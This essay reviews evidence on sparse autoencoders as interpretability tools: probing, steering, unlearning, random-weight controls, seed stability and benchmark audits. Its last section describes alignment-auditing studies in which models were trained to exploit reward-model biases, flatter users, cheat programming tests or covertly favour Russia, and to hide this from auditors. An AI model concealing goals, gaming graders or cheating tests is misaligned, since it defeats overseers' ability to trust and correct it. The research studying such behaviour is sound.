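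SAEs also seemed to have an advantage in revealing faults in datasets. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, one latent separated the two groups with a score of 0.82. It mainly responded to punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop. An ordinary probe also exposed this fault, though at first it seemed that only an SAE could. Neel Nanda, the senior author, suggested running the probe over a large collection of general text, and the tokens it scored highest were also punctuation marks.

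SAEs kept more of their advantage in a similar check on CoLA, a well-known dataset about English grammar. One latent often classified sentences as ungrammatical even though they were labelled grammatical, and many of those labels were wrong. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample. An ordinary probe could also find the mislabelled sentences, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on them. Kantamneni and Engels add that SAEs made such faults much easier to find, because descriptions of the latents are already available online.

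Kantamneni and Engels also had to explain why Anthropic researchers had found a small advantage for SAE probes. The Anthropic study had used a single dataset, and its probes took the highest value of each latent anywhere in the text instead of the value at the last token. When Kantamneni and Engels did the same, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. They then built an ordinary probe that learns how much weight to give each token, and the figure dropped to 8.7%. The Anthropic study's baseline also took the highest value of each activation, which works poorly because a single activation rarely means anything by itself.

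The two first authors write that they "really wanted SAEs to win", and whenever a promising result disappeared, it was because they had worked harder on the baseline. The team corrected its own earlier version, which is one reason the correction took only a few months. Kantamneni and colleagues presented the paper, by then peer reviewed, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, five months after releasing it.

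### Google DeepMind's test and its change of priorities

Smith and colleagues trained their probes to detect harmful requests on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B. These included harmful prompts hidden inside jailbreaks and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. They tested the probes out of distribution on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, which contained unfamiliar kinds of jailbreaks and harmless prompts that looked harmful.

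The ordinary "dense" probe, which uses every activation, scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit the training data, but about 20 together could. Those latents also did well on new prompts of the familiar kinds but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

To see whether the SAEs had lost information, the team also trained dense probes on the reconstructed activations. These probes scored only 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The further training on chat data had closed about half the gap between SAE probes and dense probes, but it reduced this larger loss only to 0.039. So the SAEs discarded some of the information probes need to generalise.

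This does not fully explain the result, and Smith and colleagues say they are unsure what does. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would work poorly. Or the concepts may exist and the SAE may have missed or blurred them, which better training could fix. The SAE may also have latents for accidental patterns in the data that are as clear as those for the real signal.

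Smith and colleagues also had a broader reason for giving SAEs a lower priority. They thought the field's large investment made most sense if SAEs were going to transform interpretability, in which case it should have been easy to find tasks where SAEs beat the baselines. But the few clear successes were mostly on narrow tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns). SAEs also had known flaws, such as latents that stay inactive on texts matching their description and specific latents that can take over cases belonging to a more general one.

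The team qualified this judgement heavily. It is hard to distinguish fundamental flaws from fixable ones, and a fairly small change to the training loss in the Matryoshka SAE design had recently reduced some of the flaws. Smith and colleagues still recommended SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour. They wanted future work to address the method's limitations rather than improve reconstructions further, and said that major progress could lead them to return to SAEs.

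Their argument relied partly on parallel negative results, which were not fully independent. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both the DeepMind project and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. Arthur Conmy, another member of the DeepMind team, co-authored the unlearning study. Only the steering study came from a separate group, at Stanford University. Researchers who work on several studies can bring the same blind spots to each, for example about which tasks are a fair test. But the DeepMind team is unlikely to have been biased against SAEs, because it had built Gemma Scope and had good reason to hope that SAEs would work.

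### Unlearning and steering

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (October 2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge from two small Gemma models. They started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions and, to exclude lucky guesses, kept only those that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This left 172 questions for one of the models.

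One latent responded to text about evolution and natural selection. A question about antibiotic resistance in bats activated it, and the model gave the right answer a probability of more than 99%. Setting the latent to zero whenever it was active made no noticeable difference. Setting it to about −20 instead made the model give a wrong answer a probability of more than 99%, while its performance on other text hardly changed.

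Farrell and colleagues had to change 10 or more latents at once to unlearn more topics. They compared the results with RMU, an existing method that retrains some of the model's weights to disrupt its activations on dangerous text and preserve them on ordinary text. Both methods could remove similar amounts of knowledge. The SAE method did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects, such as geography and US history, but seemed to do less damage to predictions of general web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the way of using them would have to improve a lot.

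It is also unclear how much the particular latents mattered. When Farrell and colleagues replaced the latents' directions with random ones, unlearning became much worse on one model but no worse on the other. Other researchers soon defended unlearning with SAEs in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025).

The main steering comparison came in January 2025. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took 500 concepts for each layer they studied from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, then tried to make Gemma models include each concept in their answers to ordinary instructions. To steer with an SAE, they added a multiple of the latent's direction to the model's activations as it generated each answer.

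A language model judged each answer and gave it 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 1 and 1 points scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. A zero in any category makes the whole score zero, so a steered model gets no credit for repeating the concept's name over and over.

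Telling the model to include the concept scored 0.894 on average. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of extra weights, scored 0.615. Difference in means, which scored 0.239, subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and steers with the result. SAEs scored 0.165, lower than all three but higher than some methods that use labels, including steering along the direction of a linear probe, which scored 0.098.

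Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method could detect the concepts in text. SAEs scored 0.695, compared with 0.942 for the difference in means and 0.940 for a linear probe. When the researchers used labelled examples instead of the published descriptions to find the best latent for each concept, the SAE score rose to 0.917. Many of the detection failures were therefore due to bad descriptions rather than bad latents, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions partly caused the SAEs' poor performance. The task was also rather easy, since a classifier that only counted words, without using the model's activations, scored 0.914. The latents chosen with labelled examples were no better for steering, though, and scored only 0.157.

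### Replies to the steering result

Four months later, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argued that Wu and colleagues had used the wrong latents. A latent can respond to a concept in the text without making the model write about it. One latent in an early layer responded to the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if continuing from "primary". A latent in a later layer promoted the word "hair", and amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

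Arad and colleagues find latents of the useful kind with an output score. They first read off from a latent's direction which 20 tokens it should promote. Then they amplify the latent while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience," and check whether any of those tokens becomes likely. This takes one run of the model per latent and no labelled data. They discarded latents with low output scores and repeated the steering test on Gemma-2-9B:

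| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as tested by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, high output scores only | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The score in the bottom row is about three times the original SAE result and not far below LoRA's. But selecting latents accounts for only part of the improvement. Even without this selection, Arad and colleagues got much higher SAE scores than Wu and colleagues, and at layer 31 this unexplained difference makes up three quarters of the total gain. Some other difference between the experiments must have mattered, which makes the original numbers look less reliable too.

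Discarding a latent also removes its concept from the sparse autoencoders' average, while the averages for prompting and LoRA still include the difficult concepts. In another experiment, on latents from all layers, even a threshold ten times lower than the one in the bottom row removed about 60% of them. If someone wants to steer a model towards a particular concept, the latent for that concept may be among those removed.

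Jørgensen and Hansen replied in May 2026 with a different remedy. They replaced the automatic descriptions of latents with labels from people, using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their posts by topic, such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they measured how well the latent's activity in a post predicted the tag. They dropped rare tags and latents with very low output scores, kept the 50 best matches, and tried to steer Gemma-2-9B towards each tag with its matching latent.

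At several of the sites, SAEs now scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though still below prompting. The output score made only a modest difference, so the better labels and the choice of the best matches probably accounted for most of the improvement. Among latents with their original descriptions, those the procedure picked also steered better than random ones.

The paper's subtitle claims that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines", but the comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from Wu and colleagues, who had measured it on other concepts. Prompting scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with the original concepts, possibly because the tags are simpler, so LoRA might well have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen can partly answer this objection, because SAEs nearly caught up with prompting on the points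 for including the concept, which easier tags alone would not explain.

They also say that they chose the steering strength separately for each latent, and that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all. But Wu and colleagues write that they chose the strength separately for every concept. If so, this can't explain why SAEs did poorly in the original test.

The replies overturn some of the original result. Poor descriptions and poor selection partly caused the weak steering scores, and a well-chosen latent can have the effect that its label suggests. The claim that the difference in means beats SAEs is also doubtful now, since Arad and colleagues got a higher score at layer 31 even with all latents. But no version of the method has beaten prompting, and the versions that come close to LoRA differ somewhat from the method that Wu and colleagues tested. Their test measured how well an SAE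 with its published descriptions could steer towards a given concept, while the replies mostly show that some latents steer well and that researchers can find them with extra work. If that work requires thousands of labelled posts, a practitioner could use the same posts to compute a difference in means or train LoRA, without an SAE.

Choosing which latents to steer with remains a problem even after these replies. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, in tests of several selection methods, the highest-ranked latents are not always the most effective and steering with more of them does not steadily help.

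### Why baseline tests are quick

Gemma Scope came out in August 2024. The unlearning study followed two months later, the steering study after five and the probing study after six. All three used Gemma Scope's SAEs, so none of the teams had to train a full collection of their own, which would have been the expensive part. The remaining work took little money or computing time. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each synthetic example, and Jørgensen and Hansen could run their whole experiment for most of the websites within a day on a single machine.

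Shared benchmarks also help. Arad and colleagues used the same benchmark as the original study, so readers could see where the results disagreed. Other researchers added the unlearning experiment to a standard benchmark for SAEs. The probing study's tests are now available as a software package, *sae probes*, which runs them on a model and layer the user chooses. Researchers can therefore compare a new SAE design with the old baselines soon after its release.

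Baseline tests also don't require agreement about what a concept is or what a model believes. Critics and supporters of SAEs can disagree about both and still accept that the baseline's score of 0.999 is higher than the SAE probe's. This makes the result very clear evidence about which method performed better on the specified task.

### How baseline tests mislead

A baseline test can measure something that matters little to the method's supporters. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, raised this objection to the DeepMind result, arguing that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce probes that generalise better. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not specifically a claim about SAEs. A commenter on the same post added that an SAE's latents contain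 less information than the activations they come from, which puts the SAE probe at a disadvantage.

The commenter compared the situation to that of a general commanding foreign troops whose idea of honour differs slightly from his own. He needs to understand their idea to predict their behaviour, but if he wants to know whether they are honourable by his standards, he should test for that directly. A dense probe tests for the researchers' concept of harm, while an SAE may have found the model's own, slightly different concept, which this test would count as a failure.

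Nanda replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it still counts against SAEs if ordinary probes can do it and SAEs can't. He would have accepted a slightly lower score, but a large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. This is a good answer if the claim is that SAEs are practical monitoring tools. It is less convincing as evidence about whether SAEs reveal how a model works internally, since Nanda allowed that harmful intent might not be a real concept in the model.

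Even tasks that suit SAEs better can have simple solutions. Marks and his colleagues used an SAE to correct a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They identified the latents related to gender and switched them off, without any data that separated gender from profession. Researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the text also works well. Marks accepted that this made the original success less impressive, but he still thinks SAEs could help with harder problems of this type.

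Unequal effort can also bias the comparison towards either side. The early probing results favoured SAEs because the baselines were weak, while the original steering result probably underrated SAEs because of how the latents had been described and selected. Kantamneni and colleagues used a single layer of the model for all 113 datasets, the one where the baselines did best on average. A reader objected that some concepts may be clear only in other layers, which would hurt a probe with 16 latents more than a dense probe that can combine thousands of weak signals. Someone replied that the objection was fair in principle but that the choice of layer was unlikely to make a big difference. Running the test on several layers would settle whether it does.

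The most basic difficulty is that probes, LoRA and the difference in means all use labelled examples of the concept, while an SAE is trained without any. Methods that use labels should do better where labels exist, so a narrow loss there would not be strong evidence against SAEs. Prompting doesn't need labelled examples, but someone has to name the concept first, and Jørgensen and Hansen point out that developers train models specifically to follow instructions. SAEs have their best chance on problems that nobody has named yet, but it is hard to say in advance what a correct answer to those problems would be. Kantamneni and Engels suggest one way to measure performance on such problems, which is to give researchers a short time to do a lot of interpretability work, such as finding the faults in a dataset, and see whether those with SAEs get more done.

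## Random controls and audits of the benchmarks

Researchers who design new SAEs usually compare them with older ones by scoring how well each SAE reconstructs activations, how easily a language model can describe its latents, and how well it does on a few standard tasks. These scores are useful only if an SAE that has found real concepts scores higher than one that hasn't. A random control can check this by comparing an SAE with a version whose learned part is partly or wholly random, but a baseline test can't, because it compares SAEs with a different method.

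Suppose the baker grades the SAE's short notes by showing each one to a colleague, who has to pick out the bakes it belongs to. He then wires the sensors up at random, and the new notes get almost the same grade. The grade is therefore no evidence that the original notes describe what happens in the oven. They may still be accurate, but the baker needs another way to find out. Similarly, if a random control scores as well as a trained SAE, the metric does not distinguish between them, but this does not show that SAEs fail.

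### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested a great many places without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. In its example, the language model BERT was given random weights, but some patterns in its activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe did better than guessing.

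A standard statistical correction removes chance correlations, but it does not remove effects that are well above chance and no larger than in a random network. Such effects can occur because a random network still passes on information about the words it receives. For these cases, the paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, had already compared SAEs trained on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each latent, then used the description to judge whether the marked words in a text were the ones that activated the latent. In many settings, latents from the random copies scored about as well as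 latents from the trained models. However, the score fell almost to chance when the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of its usual representation of each token.

In the random copies, latents in both early and late layers mostly responded to one token or a few, while in the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. A latent that responds only to the word "lion" is easy to describe correctly, but an SAE can find one even if the language model has learned nothing. The score measured whether a description fits, but many readers took it as evidence that the SAE had found something the model had learned.

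The paper's original title was *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, and later critics of SAEs cite it under that name. The new title describes a failure of the metrics, which is closer to what the experiment shows.

Some random controls do separate trained models from random ones. Anthropic researchers tried one in 2023 on a one-layer model, and the description scores clearly separated the trained model from the random one. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random copies of the smallest Pythia models, though the gap was narrower for larger models. In a 2024 study of models trained on chess games, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones.

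### Recovering known features

Researchers have no list of true concepts, but they can build artificial activations from features they choose. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026). They made each activation, a list of 100 numbers, by adding together about 20 random directions from a set of 3,200. They then trained four SAE designs with the ideal settings for this data, exactly 3,200 latents with about 20 active per input.

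They measured reconstruction by the explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

Here E is the average over all inputs. A perfect reconstruction gives 1, and always guessing the average input gives 0. They also looked for the latent closest to each true feature, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

In the simpler version of the test, all features were equally common. Three designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK had a latent with a similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input, and Korznikov and colleagues think this strict rule leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK's success also shows that the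 other designs did not fail for lack of information.

In the more realistic version, the most common features were up to 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The most common tenth of the features accounts for about 63% of all feature activity, so an SAE can reconstruct most of the data while missing nearly all the other features.

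Real features are probably related to each other, unlike the ones in this test. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with related features. TopK did best again. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between true and learned features was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other designs.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

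For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built three partly random SAEs:

- In the frozen decoder, each latent's direction is random and never changes. The encoder still learns when to activate it.
- In the frozen encoder, the patterns that activate each latent are random. Training sets only the activation thresholds and the directions in the decoder.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts at random and may move, but its cosine similarity to the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more.

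The researchers compared these controls with fully trained SAEs on several tasks. For interpretability, a language model used a description of each latent to predict which texts would activate it. For sparse probing, they classified texts with a single latent. For causal editing, they replaced some latents for one subject with those for another. For example, they swapped some "Paris" latents for "Tokyo" latents to make the model output that Paris is in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

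The abstract reports that random versions scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The detailed results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show where two of these pairs come from:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
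| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder got the probing score of 0.69, and the soft-frozen one got the editing score of 0.73. No single random version matched the trained SAE on everything. In statistical tests across three layers from two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Training therefore improves the scores somewhat, but less than one would expect if the metrics mainly measured whether an SAE had found the right concepts.

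The editing scores should also be measured from a baseline of 0.5. Each score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. One frozen SAE on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and scored 0.5 on probing, the same as guessing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Measured from the baseline, the frozen decoder in the table achieves only about a quarter of the trained SAE's editing performance.

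The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE overall, but it is also the least random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Each latent can therefore move a long way towards a real concept. Its encoder can also learn freely.

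Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with any of the 73,728 starting directions. This rules out an exact match but not a useful partial one. Their experiment with a stricter similarity limit of 0.95 addresses that possibility better. The stricter limit leaves much less room for learning, yet the probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681.

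They also tested TopK on real activations, where its frozen versions again scored close to the trained one. They conclude that TopK had succeeded on artificial data because of the simplified setup. But if the scores cannot show whether an SAE has found real features, similar scores cannot show that TopK failed to find them in real activations. Elsewhere they are more careful and call their findings a critique of evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

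### Training again with a different random seed

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. If a model had one true set of concepts and SAEs could find it, the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize total similarity. Two paired latents counted as shared if the similarity was at least 0.7 for both their encoder directions and their decoder directions.

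Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 latents, shared 42% of their latents. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unshared latents had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single SAE misses concepts that another would find.

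Agreement between SAEs depends on their design and training. Earlier studies had found more than 90% agreement on GPT-2 using smaller SAEs with an older design, ReLU, and Paulo and Belrose confirmed that ReLU is more stable than TopK. But TopK was best at recovering the known features in the artificial data, so a more stable design is not necessarily more accurate.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds. With 64 active latents per token, 64% of latents recurred with both of the other seeds. This share fell to 56% with 128 active latents and to 3% with 256, where most latents were almost never active. Stability mostly rose with longer training. The researchers could predict fairly well from a single SAE which latents would recur, mainly by checking whether other latents had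 similar directions.

These experiments come closer to settling the question than the random controls do, because they directly test the claim that SAEs find a unique set of concepts. If that claim were true, SAEs trained with different random seeds would learn the same features, and the SAEs tested did not. The results don't rule out the weaker claim that SAEs provide one useful description among several, which is how Paulo and Belrose recommend viewing them.

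### An audit of the standard benchmark

SAEBench is the most widely used collection of tests for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), SAEBench co-author Chanin audited six of these tests. He checked whether a test gives the same SAE the same score twice, whether scores rise as an SAE trains, and whether they distinguish better SAEs from worse ones. He also checked three kinds of test on artificial data, where he could measure an SAE's true quality.

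Two tests, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), failed several of these checks. SCR is based on the experiment in which Marks and his colleagues made a classifier rely less on gender. It measures how much of such a bias disappears when researchers switch off the latents linked to that bias. In TPP, researchers switch off the latents most relevant to one category, such as a profession, and measure whether this harms the probe for that category more than the probes for others.

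On the artificial data, Chanin included a perfect SAE made from the true features. It scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. TPP scores at the standard setting had almost no correlation with true quality. When the tests switched off 500 latents instead of the standard 10, both scores fell during training on a real language model, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

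The other tests were noisier than researchers had assumed. He ran each test five times on the same SAE with different seeds and calculated how far apart two single scores must be to count as different:

smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

Here s is the standard deviation of the five scores. For SAEBench's original probing test with a single latent, s was about 0.009 and the smallest reliable difference was 0.035. This is larger than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 in the frozen-decoder experiment, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three seeds, which reduces the noise.

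Telling similar SAEs apart was harder still. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each and scored them on 34 metrics. He could confidently distinguish differences between the variants from chance on only seven metrics, four of which measured reconstruction. On several others, each seed produced a different best variant, so a researcher who trained each variant once could easily have published a chance result as an improvement.

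The newer probing test was the most reliable test apart from reconstruction. It uses the 113 datasets from the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, while the original version uses five. The negative probing result of 2025 therefore used some of the best material available for evaluating SAEs. The audit was limited because most of its checks on real activations used a single language model, and its artificial data could not test interpretability or causal editing.

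Average scores can also hide problems with the most active latents. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that most interpretability scores weight every latent equally, although a few latents account for much of the activity. In some SAEs, the ten most frequently active latents made up more than 30% of the total activity on an input. They found SAEs that scored well on average but whose dominant latents were harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate each other.

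### When one direction dominates the score

Many language models produce a few activations that are far larger than the rest. These massive activations can put almost all the variance along a single direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that this distorts both reconstruction scores and rankings of important latents.

Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but about 99.9% of that variance was in a single dominant direction. The SAEs left 33% of the variance in all other directions unexplained, and most of the information about the text should be in those directions. This barely lowered the overall score because those directions contained only about 0.1% of the total variance.

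The ranking problem arises because an SAE can reconstruct the dominant direction from many different combinations of latents, and each seed produces a different one. Removing one of these latents does a lot of damage, so they appear the most important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 highest-ranked latents had no match in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

Delisle and Tan fixed this by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, 4% to 39.5% of the top 50 latents recurred across seeds before the change, and 73% to 99.5% did afterward. Across all latents, agreement between seeds stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations explain only part of the seed dependence.

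A simpler correction leaves the SAE unchanged and excludes latents aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking. The researchers tried it on a steering task, in which they changed five latents to make a model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. With latents from the original ranking, the success rate was 0% on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. With the corrected ranking, it was 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%. These rates are still low, but they show that the SAEs contained usable latents for the task that the original ranking had not selected.

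### How flawed metrics affect the speed of verdicts

Flawed metrics can delay a negative verdict because researchers see scores improve and assume the method is improving too. The random control on a one-layer model dates from 2023, but Heap and colleagues did not publish their test on larger models until January 2025, and the frozen SAEs followed in February 2026. Training time doesn't explain the gap, since each of the frozen SAEs took about 12 hours to train on a single graphics processor. Freezing part of an SAE also requires no new technique. The early control's result on a small model was reassuring, which may have made repeating it seem less urgent.

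The delay was longer for the claim that latents match real concepts than for the claim that SAEs are useful. Researchers can test usefulness against baselines without defining a good latent, and the negative probing result came out a year before the frozen SAEs. Having many researchers on SAEs helped less with the claim about concepts, since most of them relied on the same few scores, and repeated use of a score does not average out its flaws.

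Bad metrics can also make a negative result unreliable. A team that built a nearly perfect SAE and tested it with SCR might have abandoned it, and one that chose latents by the uncorrected ranking might have given up on steering. However, massive activations do not overturn the main negative results of 2024 and 2025, because those studies used Gemma models, and Delisle and Tan found little distortion in the Gemma 2 models or the original Gemma Scope SAEs. In their task, steering Gemma-2-2B succeeded 64% to 65% of the time with or without the correction.

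## Evidence from methods in working use

A benchmark tests a method on a task that researchers chose in advance. People who apply the method for their own purposes also learn whether it is worth using and how well it works on inputs that nobody thought to test. This evidence doesn't depend on the flawed SAE metrics, but people mostly report the uses that worked and often don't try a second method on the same problem. A tool's developers may also be the only people able to assess it.

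### Searching for hidden behaviour

After the negative comparisons of 2024 and 2025, the main case for SAEs was that they might help people investigate faults that nobody had identified. In 2025, Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic tested this kind of investigation in an "auditing game". They trained a language model to exploit biases in reward models, which are automatic graders used in training chatbots, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues write in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025) that methods from the game informed later audits of production models.

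Three wins out of four don't show how much the SAEs contributed, because teams differ in skill and the same team can't play once with them and once without, since it would already know the answer the second time. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* gets around this by having AI agents play, since every run can start afresh. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of runs, or 42% when an outer process combined many agents' findings. The researchers concluded that interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were key to winning. They had used the same game while developing the agent, so its success rate may be unrepresentative.

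In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 56 models. They trained each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool, making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour each time. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

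With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which did not use activations, raised this to 58.0%. A second language model wrote many varied pieces of text, and the audited model continued them outside the usual chat format. SAEs brought little benefit except on models that were sceptical of AI regulation. In one group of these models, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts with SAEs and 1 of 16 without. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 attempts on the same models.

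Some of the failures came from the agent. One behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the tests' expected answers. The SAE tool gave the agent a good clue, latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. A human investigator might have followed up the clue. Sheshadri and colleagues found the same problem with other tools, which they call a gap between what a tool can surface and what an agent can use. The SAEs may also have lacked latents for behaviours added later, because they were a public set made for the original Llama model.

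The results also depended on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour into a model. Tools that read or change activations did best on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had been only lightly trained not to confess. On these models, the agent's success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with the tools, averaged over five of them. On models trained more strongly not to confess, the agent did slightly worse with the same tools than with chat alone. Interpretability may have looked more useful in the 2025 auditing game partly because that game also used descriptive documents, and partly because the earlier agent could search the training data.

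Another evaluation by Anthropic tested three interpretability tools that had each helped in earlier auditing games. Agents predicted a model's behaviour from its transcripts, and some could also use a tool to query its activations up to five times. Across two target models and three families of predictor, none of the tools made predictions more accurate than the transcripts alone did. In one case a tool gave the agent a helpful clue about why the model had made an error, so a tool can help in individual cases even when it shows no benefit on average.

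A method's use in a laboratory's real audits is harder to interpret. Anthropic credits a different agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, with surfacing behaviours described in the system card published with Claude 4, including a "spiritual bliss" state that conversations tended to drift into. The agent had found seven of ten implanted behaviours in tests, but people had to read through many transcripts to pick out the real problems. This is evidence that automated conversations contribute to audits, but it is not evidence for or against SAEs. Laboratories have also used SAEs directly to investigate models. Sheshadri and colleagues cite *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) as an example of SAEs exposing features linked to problematic behaviour.

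### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attribute the mixed record to the kind of task SAEs were used for. In the negative studies, researchers started with a concept and used the SAE to detect it, steer towards it or remove it. In the studies that went well, they started with a question and used the SAE to find concepts that answered it. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are especially good at the second kind of task, because they provide a list of concepts that is short enough to search but still includes some that researchers did not expect.

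Their best example is a study by Movva and colleagues of what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines and selected the latents that best predicted engagement. A language model then described each latent in words, producing hypotheses such as that headlines about protests attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, including asking a language model for ideas, and people judged its hypotheses more helpful.

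An unreliable latent does less harm in this kind of work. If a latent responds to only 60% of headlines about protests, a monitor built on it would miss the other 40%. But a researcher who has read the latent's description can label all the headlines directly, without the latent, and check whether those about protests get more clicks.

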